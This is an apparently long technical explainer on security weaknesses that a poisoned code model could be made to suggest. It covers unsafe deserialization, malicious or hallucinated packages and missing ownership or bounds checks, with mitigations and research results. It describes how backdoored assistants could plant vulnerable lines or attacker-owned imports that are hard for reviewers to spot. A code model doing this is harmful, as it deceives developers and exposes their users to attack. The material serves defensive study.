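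The check also examines only the text of the path, so if the folder contains a symbolic link, which is an entry that points to another location, the function will follow it out of the folder. The check allows every file in the folder, so if all customers' reports are stored there, one customer can download another's by guessing its name, unless the program checks who is asking.

In every case, an attacker can read only what the operating system lets the program read. On a typical server, that includes the source code, configuration files and any keys stored in them. Running the program under an account that can read few files limits this exposure, but the program must always be able to read its own code.

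Saving an uploaded file under the name the user gave it can let an attacker overwrite other files. *Uploading Files*, a Flask guide from Pallets, gives the example of an upload named `../../../../home/username/.bashrc`. If the program saves the file under that name, it may overwrite a settings file that runs commands whenever the user opens a terminal, and the attacker's text would then run as code. The guide tells developers to pass the name through `secure_filename()` first, which turns it into `home_username_.bashrc`, a plain filename with no folder path. Two users can still upload files with the same name, so many programs generate a random name for each upload and keep the original only as a label.

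## Why does unsafe deserialization let an attacker run code?

Programs also accept data structures from outside, such as a saved shopping basket or a settings file. Serialization turns an object into text or bytes that the program can store or send, and deserialization rebuilds the object. In some formats, the data can also name a function for the program to call while rebuilding the object, so an attacker who writes the data can choose what code runs on the server.

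| Insecure line | Safe line |
|---|---|
| `pickle.loads(data)` | `json.loads(data)` |
| `yaml.load(text, Loader=yaml.Loader)` | `yaml.safe_load(text)` |

Unsafe deserialization is classified as CWE-502. Aghakhani et al. and Rubel et al. each trained models to produce a payload from this class.

### How data can name a function

JSON, a common text format, describes only plain data: text, numbers, true and false, empty values, lists, and pairs of names and values. If a program saves an order as JSON, the file might contain a product number and a quantity. The program that reads the file needs its own code to turn those values back into an order object.

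Python's `pickle` module converts objects to bytes and rebuilds them later. According to its official documentation, *pickle*, pickled data contains the names of classes and functions but none of their code, so the loader has to import each one by name. It also has to call some of them, because calling a function with the right arguments is often the easiest way to rebuild an object. To restore a date, for instance, the loader imports `datetime.date` and calls it with the stored year, month and day.

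The loader does the same with any other function that the data names, which makes an attack possible:

1. The attacker writes pickle data that names a standard Python function for starting other programs, with a command as its argument.
2. They send it where the program expects a saved object, such as in a cookie or an uploaded file.
3. The loader imports the function and calls it.
4. The command runs with all the program's permissions, and only then does the loader return a result.

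The attacker doesn't have to put their own code on the server first, because the function comes with Python. Checking the result after unpickling doesn't prevent the attack. MITRE's *CWE-502* gives the example of a server that unpickles a login token from a request and then checks the token's signature. The attacker's command runs before the server can reject the token.

### PyYAML's loaders

YAML is a text format often used for settings files. Most YAML files contain the same kinds of plain data as JSON, but a value can also carry a tag that states its type. PyYAML, the usual Python library for YAML, has tags for Python objects. One of them, `!!python/object/apply`, can call functions in Python's standard library, as PyCharm Security's *YML100* explains.

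| Text in the file | `yaml.safe_load(text)` | `yaml.load(text, Loader=yaml.Loader)` |
|---|---|---|
| `port: 8443` | The port number, under its name | The same |
| `ports: !!python/tuple [80, 443]` | An error | The two numbers, as a Python tuple |
| A tag that names a function to call | An error | Whatever the function returns, after it has run |

A test with an ordinary settings file would pass with either loader. The name `yaml.Loader` also doesn't indicate that the loader is unsafe. PyYAML keeps the name for compatibility as an alias for `UnsafeLoader`, the original loader, which attackers could easily exploit through untrusted input.

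For years, `yaml.load(text)` used that loader unless the programmer chose another. PyYAML's developers changed this in stages:

| PyYAML version | What `yaml.load(text)` does |
|---|---|
| Before 5.1 | Uses the unsafe loader |
| 5.1 (March 2019) | Prints a warning and uses a new loader, `FullLoader` |
| 5.2 (December 2019) | The same, but `FullLoader` no longer accepts `python/object/apply` |
| 6.0 (October 2021) and later | Stops with an error, because the programmer must name a loader |

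When PyYAML introduced `FullLoader`, the project described it as avoiding "all known code execution paths", but that claim did not hold up for long. The changelog for version 5.2, released less than nine months later, records the removal of the tag that calls functions. In January 2021, version 5.4 moved the remaining tags for arbitrary Python objects to the unsafe loader. PyYAML's guidance advises against using `FullLoader` on untrusted data, so `safe_load` is the right choice in any version.

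#### What this means for payloads learned from old code

A code model trained on old repositories may suggest `yaml.load(text)` without a loader. This call is exploitable in PyYAML versions before 5.1, much less exploitable in 5.4, and fails in 6.0, so a reviewer has to know which version the program installs.

The error in PyYAML 6.0 protects the program only until someone fixes it. One developer in a PyYAML bug report went back to version 5.4.1 to get their tests working again. Another obvious fix is to add `Loader=yaml.Loader`, which looks like the normal setting but brings back the original weakness. If a developer asks an assistant to fix the error, a backdoored model has another chance to suggest that line.

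A payload that names `yaml.Loader` works with both old and current versions of PyYAML, because PyYAML changed only the default and still includes the unsafe loader. The SSLv3 payload, by contrast, stopped working because OpenSSL removed the protocol.

Switching to `safe_load` can break a program whose files contain Python tags, which `yaml.dump` can write when the program saves its own objects. The developer can load trusted copies of those files once with the old loader, convert the objects to plain data, and save the result with `yaml.safe_dump`.

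### Why pickle has no safe mode

PyYAML can offer a safe loader because the Python tags are an addition to YAML, and most files don't need them. Pickle, by contrast, normally restores objects by importing classes and functions by name and calling them. Without this step, a loader could not restore even a date. The documentation therefore tells programmers to unpickle only data they trust.

Programmers can write a restricted loader that accepts only certain names. Python's documentation includes one that allows five harmless built-in classes, including `range` and `set`. A real application would need to allow more, and each addition gives an attacker something else to call. MITRE warns about gadgets, pieces of existing code that an attacker can run in a harmful sequence during deserialization. Researchers keep finding new ones, so MITRE does not consider a list of permitted classes enough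 by itself.

JSON is a better choice than pickle for data from outside the program. According to Python's documentation, loading untrusted JSON does not in itself let anyone run code. The program should build its own object from the values it expects, with a line such as `Order(product=int(d["product"]), quantity=int(d["quantity"]))`. This takes more code than `pickle.loads(data)`, which is one reason a developer might accept the insecure suggestion. The program still needs to check the values, since a quantity of minus five is valid JSON.

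If a program has to keep using pickle, it can sign the data with Python's `hmac` module. When the program saves an object, it computes a tag from the data and a secret key, and it checks the tag before loading the object. Someone without the key can't produce a valid tag for altered data. As with encryption, the key must stay out of the source code.

Inspecting a suspicious pickle file with `python -m pickle file` is also unsafe, because the command loads the file and would run an attacker's function. `python -m pickletools file` lists the file's instructions without running them.

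#### Machine-learning models

A malicious pickle inside a model file runs as soon as someone loads the model. MITRE treats this as a case of the same weakness, which it lists as often prevalent in AI products. One of its examples is a platform for managing AI models on which a crafted pickled object in a model file could run code.

PyTorch, a neural network library, saves models with pickle. Since version 2.6, released in January 2025, `torch.load(path)` has used a restricted loader by default. A backdoored code model can turn off the restriction by suggesting `torch.load(path, weights_only=False)` instead of the safe `torch.load(path, weights_only=True)`. Even the restricted loader had a flaw that let attackers run code in versions up to 2.5.1. The safetensors format avoids the problem by storing only the model's numbers and a plain description of them.

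### When the same call is harmless

Unsafe deserialization is exploitable only if an attacker can influence the data. A program can safely use pickle to save and reload its own results if nobody else can change the file.

| Where the data comes from | Can an attacker exploit `pickle.load`? |
|---|---|
| A file in a folder that only the program's own account can write to | No, unless they already control that account or the whole machine |
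| A cookie or an uploaded file, without a signature | Yes |
| A shared folder or cache server | Yes, if they can write to it |
| A model from a public website | Yes, if they uploaded it or took over the uploader's account |

A reviewer usually sees the lines that a developer changed and a few lines around them. Suppose a change adds `report = pickle.load(f)`. The line that opens the file may be in another function, and the file's path may come from a settings file. Even if the reviewer traces the path to its source, they can't tell from the code who can write to the file's folder, because the server's administrator sets those permissions.

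The call can also become dangerous later, if another developer adds a feature that saves customers' uploads to the folder it reads from. That change contains no deserialization, so its reviewer has no reason to look for the call.

For YAML, the reviewer can often ask for `safe_load` instead of asking where the data comes from. If the file contains only ordinary settings, the program works as before and stays safe even if the source of the file changes later. Replacing pickle takes more work, so the reviewer may have to ask about the data's source.

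### The React attacks of December 2025

Attackers widely exploited a deserialization flaw in React, a JavaScript library for building web pages. React Server Components let a site run some of its React code on the server, and the browser and server exchange data in a format called Flight. Smashing Magazine's *Weaponizing And Defending The React Flight Protocol* (2026) explains that Flight is a deserialization system because it rebuilds references to executable code from text.

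Lachlan Davidson reported the flaw on 29 November 2025, and React (2025) published it with a fix on 3 December. It received the highest possible severity score, 10.0. NIST's *CVE-2025-55182* (2025) classifies it as CWE-502 and attributes it to unsafe deserialization of data from web requests.

Part of the flaw was that the server didn't check whether a property name in a request belonged to the data itself. JavaScript objects inherit some properties, including built-in functions, from a shared parent object, so a request could refer to one of these instead. An attacker could then run code on the server with a single crafted request, without logging in.

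Developers could expose their sites to this flaw without writing any insecure code themselves. Microsoft's *Defending against the CVE-2025-55182 (React2Shell) vulnerability in React Server Components* (2025) notes that default configurations were vulnerable. A site that supported Server Components could be vulnerable even if its own code defined no functions for browsers to call. Sites that ran React only in the browser were safe. The flaw also affected Next.js and several other frameworks that used the vulnerable packages.

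Cloudflare's *React2Shell and related RSC vulnerabilities threat brief* reports scanning and attempted attacks within hours of the flaw's announcement. On 5 December, the US cybersecurity agency CISA added the flaw to its list of vulnerabilities under active attack. It first set a deadline of 26 December for applying the fix, then moved the deadline up to 12 December.

JPCERT/CC's *Multiple Threat Actors Rapidly Exploit React2Shell* (2026), from Japan's computer emergency response centre, describes attacks on one server. On the afternoon of 5 December, an attacker installed cryptocurrency-mining software. Over the next two days, several attackers added malware, including backdoors (here meaning hidden ways into a computer, not poisoned behaviour in a model). The owners found out only on the evening of 7 December, after a user reported that someone had replaced the website with a warning to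 install the fix. During those three days, the server received suspicious requests from more than 100 internet addresses.

Microsoft found several hundred compromised machines, but reported that most successful exploits came from red teams, security testers who attack systems with permission. Cisco Talos' *UAT-10608* describes an automated criminal operation that compromised 766 machines within 24 hours. The researchers got their figures from the attackers' control panel, which was open without a password. About 92% of the machines had exposed database credentials and 78% had exposed private SSH keys, which can give access to other servers. The Microsoft and Talos counts each cover only what one company could see, so neither gives the total number of victims.

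Installing the fix did not remove malware or make stolen keys useless, so owners also had to check for intruders and replace their keys. The fixed versions soon needed updating again because, on 11 December, React announced further flaws in the same packages. These flaws could crash a server or expose its source code.

The attacks could spread this fast because many sites ran the same vulnerable code, so attackers could try the same request on all of them. A `pickle.loads` call in one company's program would be harder to find from outside, because an attacker has to discover which input reaches it. Someone who had planted that suggestion in a code model would at least know what kind of call to look for.

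## What does a suggested import give an attacker?

An attacker who gets a model to suggest an import may not need to find a vulnerable program. If the attacker owns the package, any developer who installs it puts malicious code on their own machine, and the attacker doesn't need to know who they are.

### How a package gets into a program

A package is a bundle of code that programmers can reuse. Most Python packages come from a public registry called PyPI, and most JavaScript packages from npm. Anyone with an email address can upload to either, and neither reviews first-time uploads, as Churilov (2026) notes in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*.

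Suppose a code model suggests an import that the developer has never used. Python stops with an error because the module is missing, so the developer types `pip install` and a name. The installer, pip, finds the package on PyPI, chooses a version, and downloads it together with any other packages it depends on. The package's code can then run at three points:

| When | What runs | What the developer has done by then |
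|---|---|---|
| Installation | A build script in a Python source archive, or an npm package's install scripts | Typed the install command |
| Import | All the code at the top level of the module | Started the program or its tests |
| Call | The code inside a function | Used that function |

Many Python packages are available as wheels, which are ready-built archives that pip unpacks without running a build script. The option `--only-binary :all:` makes pip refuse source archives, and `npm install --ignore-scripts` skips install scripts. With either option, malicious code can still run later, when the program imports the package.

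Imported code has the permissions of whoever runs it. On a developer's laptop, it may be able to read the keys that give access to company servers. On a build server, it may find the password for publishing the company's software.

A malicious import can give an attacker all of this even if the developer's own code has no mistakes. The program can check every certificate and pass every query parameter correctly. The package may also do its advertised job, in which case the program passes its tests.

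In Python, the name in an import can also differ from the package's name in the registry. For example, `import yaml` uses a package called PyYAML. A developer who types the module's name after `pip install` may get somebody else's package.

### Four kinds of dangerous dependency

| Case | What the registry contains | What the attacker has to do |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker's own package | A malicious package with an unremarkable name | Publish it before developers install it |
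| A lookalike name | A malicious package alongside the known one that it imitates | Publish it under a name that people misread or mistype |
| An invented name | Nothing, until someone registers the name | Find out which name models produce, and register it first |
| An outdated version | The genuine package, with a known vulnerability in the old version | Reach the finished program and exploit the vulnerability |

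Typosquatting, or publishing packages under lookalike names, is much older than code models. In December 2019, PyPI removed `jeIlyfish`, a package that tried to steal private keys. Its third character is a capital I, while the genuine `jellyfish` has a lower-case L there. PyPI also removed `python3-dateutil`, an imitation of `python-dateutil` that contained no malicious code but depended on `jeIlyfish`, so a reviewer who read only its files would have found nothing wrong.

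People install lookalike packages in large numbers. *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* (2026) cites an experiment in which Tschacher counted 45,334 installations in two weeks across registries for Python, JavaScript and Ruby.

Dependency confusion is a related attack that uses the exact name of a private package, which exists only in a company's own repository. If an attacker publishes a package with the same name on a public registry, a badly configured installer may choose the public one. The researcher Alex Birsan used this method to run code inside Apple, Microsoft and other companies.

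An outdated version works differently, because nothing in the package is malicious. For example, `PyYAML==3.13` has an unsafe default for `yaml.load` that `PyYAML==6.0.2` does not. The old version harms a program only if the program uses that default to load YAML from an outsider, so this payload belongs with the flaws that need hostile input.

Ordinary models often suggest old library versions. In *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies* (2026), models that had to state library versions named at least one with a known vulnerability in 36.7% to 55.7% of tasks. Between 63% and 75% of the vulnerable versions were rated high or critical in severity. Most of the vulnerabilities were public before the model's training data ended, and according to the study, moving to the next minor release often does not remove them. These percentages overstate how many programs an attacker could break into, because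 a known vulnerability in a library doesn't make every program that uses it exploitable.

### Which of these have researchers planted in a model?

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), a paper by OpenAI researchers, describes how an attacker might add training data that makes a model suggest vulnerable or malicious code. The researchers also checked whether Codex, OpenAI's code model at the time, would suggest dangerous dependencies. It suggested a lookalike package if the user asked for that package by name. It generally couldn't suggest specific versions, because programmers usually list those in a separate file that was not part of Codex's input.

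Experiments since then have come close to testing a package as the payload of a poisoned code model:

| Study | What the attacker altered | What the system then suggested |
|---|---|---|
| Nguyen and colleagues | Training data of older tools that recommend library calls | Results affected by the malicious data |
| *Double Backdoored* | Training data of a code model | Correct code with malicious code added |
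| *ImportSnare* | Documents that the assistant retrieves | Packages with malicious names |
| *Trust Me, Import This* | Add-on instructions for a coding agent | Packages chosen by the attacker |

The first study, *Adversarial Attacks to API Recommender Systems* by Nguyen, Di Sipio and Di Rocco, found that malicious training data affected all three recommendation tools it covered. *Double Backdoored* (2024) poisoned language models, but the malicious code was written out in the answer, as in a function that still calculates a factorial but also steals the user's data. In *ImportSnare* (2025), success depended on which package the attacker imitated and how they altered its name. The paper suggests that very popular packages such as NumPy may be harder to replace because models have seen their names so often. *AKRASIA*, by Chua, Nambiar and colleagues (2026), also used a malicious package as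 a payload, but did so through altered prompts.

None of these experiments trained a code model to suggest an attacker's package, a lookalike, an invented name or an outdated version, so all four remain proposed payloads for poisoned models.

There is reason to expect that a model could be trained to suggest an attacker's package. *Large Language Models Can Verbatim Reproduce Long Malicious Sequences* (2025) trained models to answer a trigger with an exact text of up to 10,000 characters, and a package name is far shorter. But Aghakhani and colleagues had the least success with a function call that rarely appears in public code, and a new package's name doesn't appear there at all. An outdated version is probably the easiest of the four to plant, since ordinary models already suggest many outdated versions.

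### Package names that ordinary models invent

Researchers have measured invented package names in detail, but only in unpoisoned models. These names are accidental errors, and an attacker can exploit them only after a model makes them.

Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024) ran the largest study, *We Have a Package for You!*, which appeared at USENIX Security in 2025. They tested 16 models on Python and 14 of them on JavaScript too. About half the prompts were popular Stack Overflow questions, and the rest were programming tasks that a language model wrote from descriptions of widely used packages. Each model received 19,200 prompts per language, which gave 576,000 code samples in total.

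An import line does not reliably identify a package, so the researchers collected package names by looking for install commands in the answers, asking the model which packages its code needed, and asking it which packages would help with the original task. They compared every name with January 2024 lists of all packages on PyPI and npm.

Of the 2.23 million package names the models suggested, 440,445 (19.7%) did not exist. These included 205,474 distinct names. The average rate was 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open ones, and GPT-4 Turbo had the lowest rate, at 3.59%. These figures are minimums, because an invented name that someone had already registered would have counted as real.

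An attacker needs an invented package name that the model will suggest again. The researchers took 500 prompts that had produced such a name and ran each one ten more times. In 43% of cases the same name appeared in all ten answers, and in 39% it never reappeared. An attacker can therefore repeat prompts to find the names that recur reliably.

A check for lookalikes would miss most of the invented names because they were not misspellings of real packages. Only 13.4% of the invented Python names were within two characters of a real package, while 48.6% differed from the nearest one by six characters or more. The names of real JavaScript packages made up 8.7%.

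Registering a package name that models hallucinate can attract many downloads. Willison, in *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations*, describes an experiment in which Bar Lanyado published a harmless package called `huggingface-cli`, a name that models had repeatedly invented. It had 30,000 downloads in three months. Registry counts include automated downloads, so the number of developers who installed it was probably much lower.

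#### Newer models

Churilov gave the same prompts to five newer models in April 2026, collecting 199,840 answers, and checked the names against the live registries that November.

| Model | Share of package mentions that were invented | Share of answers with an invented name |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63% | 2.34% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.09% | 2.75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.77% | 3.39% |
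| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.80% | 2.66% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.02% | 2.15% |

GPT-5.4-mini has the lowest figure in the last column partly because it gave no usable code for 31.5% of the prompts. DeepSeek V3.2, an open model, did about as well as the commercial ones, unlike the open models of 2024. The best rate had barely changed since GPT-4 Turbo. That comparison is approximate because Churilov took package names only from install commands and import statements, while Spracklen and colleagues also asked the models for lists.

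Small open models still do much worse. In *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), 39.2% of the package names suggested by a 1.3-billion-parameter DeepSeek model did not exist. A 6.7-billion-parameter version invented 12.6% of its Python names but 44.8% of its Rust names, Rust being a less common language.

All five of Churilov's models invented the same 104 names, so an attacker who registered one of them could reach users of several companies' products. Churilov's list of shared names was online by mistake for about six months, which allowed a check on whether publication attracts attackers. In that time, people registered 25 of the 2,282 invented names, or about 1%. The share was no higher among the published names, but the groups were so small that only a large effect would have been detectable. At least one of the 25 contained malware.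 Others may be harmless, since researchers and defenders also reserve names.

With a backdoored model, an attacker could choose the package name in advance instead of searching for one, and could use a suitable trigger to limit the suggestion to one company's code. The suggestion would look to the developer just like an accidental error.

### The attacker's weak point

A malicious package has to stay on a public registry for as long as the attacker wants new victims. Anyone can download and examine it, and the registry can remove it. After that, the install command fails, even though the model still suggests the name. Nobody can disable the ECB payload this way, because the insecure mode is part of a library that many programs need.

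Removing a malicious package from a registry does not help developers who have already installed it, and companies may keep copies in their own repositories. The name can also become available again. At least 23 names that Churilov's models suggested had once belonged to malware that the registries removed. npm had put placeholders on 13 of these so that no one else could take them. PyPI keeps a list of prohibited names, but its security team told Churilov that outsiders could still register 41 of the names on an earlier version of the shared list.

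Investigators can try to trace the attacker through the registry account or the server where the package sends stolen data. The account may not identify anyone if it required only an email address. The package's name is still useful to defenders, because a company can search all its projects for it and find every affected program. A weak iteration count is harder to search for, since many harmless programs contain the same number.

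Investigators may also be able to trace a malicious suggestion to the training examples that caused it. *Beware What You Autocomplete* (2026) presents CodeTracer, a tool that does this and gave reliable results against ten poisoning strategies. However, it requires access to those training examples, which users of a commercial assistant do not have.

### Controlling what gets installed

Spracklen and colleagues warn that checking only whether a suggested package exists does not protect a developer once an attacker has registered the name. In a follow-up article, *Package Hallucinations* (2025), they add that an attacker can supply convincing documentation and a matching GitHub project.

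Methods that reduce invented package names also would not stop a backdoored model from suggesting a malicious package that exists. Spracklen and colleagues cut one model's rate of invented names from 16.1% to 2.7% by retraining it on valid answers, but its score on the HumanEval programming problems fell from 51.4% to 25.3%. *PackMonitor* (2026) aims to eliminate invented names by monitoring the model while it writes.

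#### Approved lists

A company can run its own repository that contains only approved packages. If pip can't reach any other source, an unapproved import leads to an error and a request for review. This works against malicious, lookalike and newly registered names. It stops outdated versions only if the company approves specific versions and withdraws them when someone finds a vulnerability.

With `--index-url`, pip uses the company's repository instead of PyPI, but with `--extra-index-url` it searches both and may install the public package, which is how dependency confusion happens.

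Approval also covers more code than the reviewer may realise. *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* cites a finding that installing an average npm package means trusting 79 other packages and 39 maintainers. Few people read all that code, and the paper also cites research showing that developers judge packages by reputation.

#### Lock files with hashes

A lock file records the exact version of every package in a project, including indirect dependencies. It can also record a hash of each package file. When a developer runs `pip install --require-hashes -r requirements.txt`, pip computes the hash of every download and stops if one differs from the recorded hash. For JavaScript, `npm ci` installs exactly what the lock file lists.

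A lock file that records package hashes protects a project from a package that was harmless at first and turned malicious in a later version. It doesn't protect the first installation. If the developer adds a malicious package and then creates the lock file, the file records the hash of the malware, and every later installation will match it.

Locking also keeps old versions in place after someone finds a vulnerability in them. Update bots such as Dependabot propose newer versions automatically. According to research cited in *YUL* (2026), projects with these bots upgrade 1.6 times as often as projects without them.

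#### A waiting period

Some installers can ignore anything published in the last few days, including pnpm for JavaScript (`minimumReleaseAge`) and uv for Python (`exclude-newer`). The delay gives security companies and registries time to find malware before it reaches the project. It should apply to new versions as well as new packages, since an attacker may add malicious code in an update, but urgent security fixes need an exception.

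Waiting to install newly published packages is probably less effective against a backdoored model than against an ordinary attack. The attacker has to plant the package's name before the model's training ends and can publish the package at the same time. It may therefore be months old when the first developer sees the suggestion. The malicious package `jeIlyfish` was on PyPI for almost a year before anyone reported it.

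The package's age can still be a clue. *Importing Phantoms* (2025) counts a name as invented if someone first registered the package after the model's training data ended, because the model could not have learned about it. A reviewer can compare the same two dates, although an assistant that searches the web may have a good reason to suggest a newer package.

#### Installation in isolation

A developer can install and try an unfamiliar package in a container or virtual machine that holds no passwords or keys. Malicious code then has little to steal, and restricting network access makes it harder to send anything out. Sharing the developer's home folder with the container would expose the credentials that many tools store there.

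Isolation limits the damage during testing but does not show that the package is safe. Malicious code can stay inactive until it detects that it is running on a production server, where the program needs its database password and a network connection to work.

### Agents that install packages

A coding agent can run commands and edit files as well as suggest code. If a program stops because a module is missing, the agent can install a package and try again within seconds, and the developer may see only the finished program. *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* argues that package managers never offered a good way to verify a package before installation, and that agents that set up projects on their own now remove the human from the process.

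An agent might invent fewer package names than a model without tools, because it can look packages up and gets an error if one doesn't exist, though Churilov did not test agents. But once an attacker has registered an invented name, the installation succeeds and the agent gets no sign of a problem. The malicious code then runs with whatever access the agent has, which may include the project's source code and the developer's accounts.

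Agents also choose old versions by accident. *YUL* found that agents declared an outdated dependency in 29% of runs with Claude Opus and 39% with a DeepSeek model. Not all of these outdated versions were vulnerable.

The controls described above work for agents too, if the agent cannot change them. The company's repository should be the only package source that the agent's machine can reach, and a person should approve each new name before installation. Some tools intercept install commands and block packages listed in a malware database, but this helps only after someone has reported the package.

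An agent can add a dependency by writing it directly into a project file, so monitoring install commands is not enough. For example, in a GitHub Actions workflow, which tells GitHub how to build and test a project, the agent names a component and its version, and GitHub fetches it. *YUL* therefore checks the file as the agent writes it and blocks outdated versions. Catching a malicious package with a current version number would also require checking its name.

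## Which weaknesses consist of a missing or slightly wrong check?

Some weaknesses arise because the code lacks a check that it needs, or has one that accepts slightly too much. Each line may look correct on its own, and there is no recognisable name for a reviewer to search for. Most insecure encryption settings, disabled certificate checks and malicious packages do involve such a name, for example `MODE_ECB` or `verify=False`.

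| Weakness, with CWE number | Insecure line | Safe line |
|---|---|---|
| Improper input validation (20) | `if "example.com" in url:` | `if urlparse(url).hostname == "example.com":` |
| Missing authorization (862) | `Invoice.query.filter_by(id=n)` | `Invoice.query.filter_by(id=n, owner_id=current_user.id)` |
| Off-by-one error (193) | `if (i <= 10) scores[i] = value;` | `if (i >= 0 && i < 10) scores[i] = value;` |
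| Unbounded copy (120) | `sprintf(buffer, "%s", text);` | `snprintf(buffer, sizeof(buffer), "%s", text);` |
| Use after free (416) | `free(msg); puts(msg);` | `puts(msg); free(msg);` |
| Incomplete escaping (116) | `name.replace("<", "&lt;")` | `html.escape(name)` |

The lines for validation, authorization and escaping are in Python, and the others are in C. Schuster and colleagues named the last four as possible payloads but did not test them. Unbounded copies are a partial exception to the rule about names, because a reviewer can search for `sprintf` or `strcpy`.

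### A bounds check that admits one element too many

Suppose a C program keeps ten scores in an array, `int scores[10]`. C numbers the elements from 0 to 9 and does not check an index before using it, so the programmer has to write the check.

| Value of `i` | With `i <= 10` | With `i >= 0 && i < 10` |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | Writes to the last element | Writes to the last element |
| 10 | Writes just past the end of the array | Writes nothing |
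| −1 | Writes just before the start of the array | Writes nothing |

When `i` is 10, the effect depends on what the compiler has put after the array. Those bytes may be unused or may hold another variable, such as a flag that marks the user as an administrator. To exploit the mistake, an attacker has to influence the index and usually the value written.

Changing `<=` to `<` is only a partial repair, because an `int` can be negative and −1 would still get through. Tests with indexes from 0 to 9 pass with any of these conditions. A better test tries −1 and 10 on a build that uses AddressSanitizer, a compiler option that stops the program when it touches memory just outside an array.

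Python and safe Rust stop with an error if a program asks for index 10 of a ten-element list, whose indexes run from 0 to 9, although Python accepts −1 and returns the last element. An off-by-one error in a limit can still weaken security in either language. For example, if a site means to allow five wrong passwords, the condition `failures <= 5` allows a sixth.

### Unbounded copies and freed memory

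C marks the end of a string with a zero byte. Functions such as `sprintf` keep writing until they reach the end of the input, even if the destination is full. *CodePoisonRAG* (Gadey, Marey and Dmitrienko, 2026) gives the example of a function that writes `User input: ` and a user's message into a 256-byte buffer. The label and the zero byte take up 13 bytes, so any message longer than 243 characters overflows the buffer. `snprintf` takes the buffer's size as an argument and cuts off any text that doesn't fit. It is safe only if that size is right, so a reviewer has to compare it with the buffer's declaration.

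A use after free involves two correct operations in the wrong order. `free` makes a block of memory available for reuse. If the program then reads the block through an old pointer, it may find data from somebody else's request. If the block held a function's address, an attacker who controls the new contents may be able to choose what code runs.

The two calls are side by side in the table, but in a real program the `free` may be in an error handler and the later use in another file. Safe Rust code with this mistake does not compile, so a payload in Rust would need an `unsafe` block, which a reviewer can search for.

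### A handler that does not check the owner

Authentication establishes who a user is, and authorization decides what that user may do. Suppose a customer called Ann logs in to a website and opens `/invoices/1041`. The program finds the invoice with `Invoice.query.filter_by(id=n).first_or_404()` and displays it. The site requires a login, and the database library passes the number as a parameter, which prevents SQL injection.

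Ann then changes the address to `/invoices/1042` and sees another customer's invoice. She needs only a browser, and a short script could download all the invoices in order.

The fix adds `owner_id=current_user.id` to the query. The database then finds no match for invoice 1042, and Ann gets the same "not found" page she would get for a number that doesn't exist. The owner's ID has to come from the login session, because Ann could change an ID sent in her request. Every function that edits, deletes or exports an invoice needs the same condition. Without this condition, long random invoice numbers would make guessing impractical, but anyone with a forwarded link could still open the invoice.

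A test in which Ann opens her own invoice passes with or without the fix. To find the weakness, a test has to log in as a second customer, request Ann's invoice, and pass only if the site returns "not found".

### Why an omission is hard to see

Review tools show the lines that a change adds and removes, so a reviewer can see when a developer deletes an ownership check. If a code model writes a new function without the check, the reviewer sees only added lines, all of which work, and has to notice that the check is missing.

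The program may also enforce the rule elsewhere. Some applications check ownership in a function that runs before every request, and others use database rules that hide one customer's rows from another. The short invoice query is safe in such a program, but the reviewer can't tell from the change alone.

A reviewer who has read the whole program still needs to know what it is supposed to allow. `Product.query.filter_by(id=n)` has the same form as the insecure invoice query, but it is correct in a shop where anyone may view any product. Restricting invoices to their owners would be a mistake if the company's accountants need to see them all. The rule may be in a specification, or a colleague may remember it. Similar code nearby can help. If nineteen functions in a file filter by owner and the twentieth does not, the reviewer can at least ask why.

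A comment saying that code performs a check is poor evidence that it does. Some of the insecure examples that Gadey and colleagues showed to models had comments saying the code validated all file paths when it did not.

### Checks that are almost right

A reviewer looking for a missing check can overlook a wrong one. After users log in, many sites redirect them to an address taken from the request, first checking that the address belongs to the site. The test `"example.com" in url` also accepts `https://attacker.test/?from=example.com`. An attacker can therefore send people a link to the genuine site that redirects them to a fake login page.

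GitHub's *Incomplete URL substring sanitization*, the documentation for a CodeQL rule, warns that substring tests on URLs are very prone to errors and lists them under CWE-20. Safe code extracts the host name and compares all of it. Comparing only the end is risky because `endswith("example.com")` accepts `notexample.com`. A leading dot, as in `endswith(".example.com")`, prevents this.

Incomplete escaping can also mean a single missing backslash. In a regular expression, which describes a pattern of text, an unescaped dot matches any character, so the pattern `www.example.com` accepts `wwwxexample.com`, a name that an attacker could register. The pattern `www\.example\.com` does not accept it. GitHub's *Incomplete regular expression for hostnames* covers this mistake, also under CWE-20.

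In the table's escaping example, replacing `<` stops users from adding tags to the text of a page. But if the page puts the name inside an attribute, as in `<input value="...">`, a quotation mark in the name ends the value early. The user can then add other attributes, some of which run scripts. `html.escape` prevents this by also replacing quotation marks. Whether the shorter version is exploitable depends on where another part of the program displays the name.

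### What researchers have tested

The clearest backdoor result is for CWE-20 in *Poison with Style*, where a poisoned Qwen model produced the weakness in 90.9% of relevant real scripts. The category is broad and includes nine narrower entries in that study. One of the paper's code examples is a redirect that checks whether `example.com` appears anywhere in the address. The study scored the code with CodeQL, so the result doesn't show that a model can learn to leave out a check that only the application's own rules require.

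The attack in *SABER* (2024) comes closer to producing a subtly wrong condition. It backdoors a model that writes reasoning steps for a code model to follow. When the trigger is present, the steps lead to code with valid syntax but faulty logic. In the paper's example, the code is supposed to find the largest number in a list, so a simple test would probably expose the fault, whereas a missing ownership check passes the usual tests.

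Gadey and colleagues tested models on C code without a backdoor. The models wrote code using examples retrieved from a collection of 12,053 entries. The researchers added 85 insecure entries to this collection, one for each programming request. Twenty of these requests were for C code. The table shows how many answers contained the intended weakness.

| Weakness in C | Qwen 3.5 9B | Code Llama 13B | DeepSeek-Coder-V2 16B | Code Llama, safe examples |
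|---|---|---|---|---|
| User text as a format string (listed as CWE-20) | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Copy into a fixed buffer (119) | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Unbounded `sprintf` or `scanf` (120) | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

When the researchers added security advice to the prompt, the totals out of 20 fell from 18 to 9 for Qwen, 20 to 16 for Code Llama, and 12 to 5 for DeepSeek. All three weaknesses involve functions that a reviewer can search for, such as `strcpy`, `sprintf` and `syslog`, so the results don't cover off-by-one errors or use after free.

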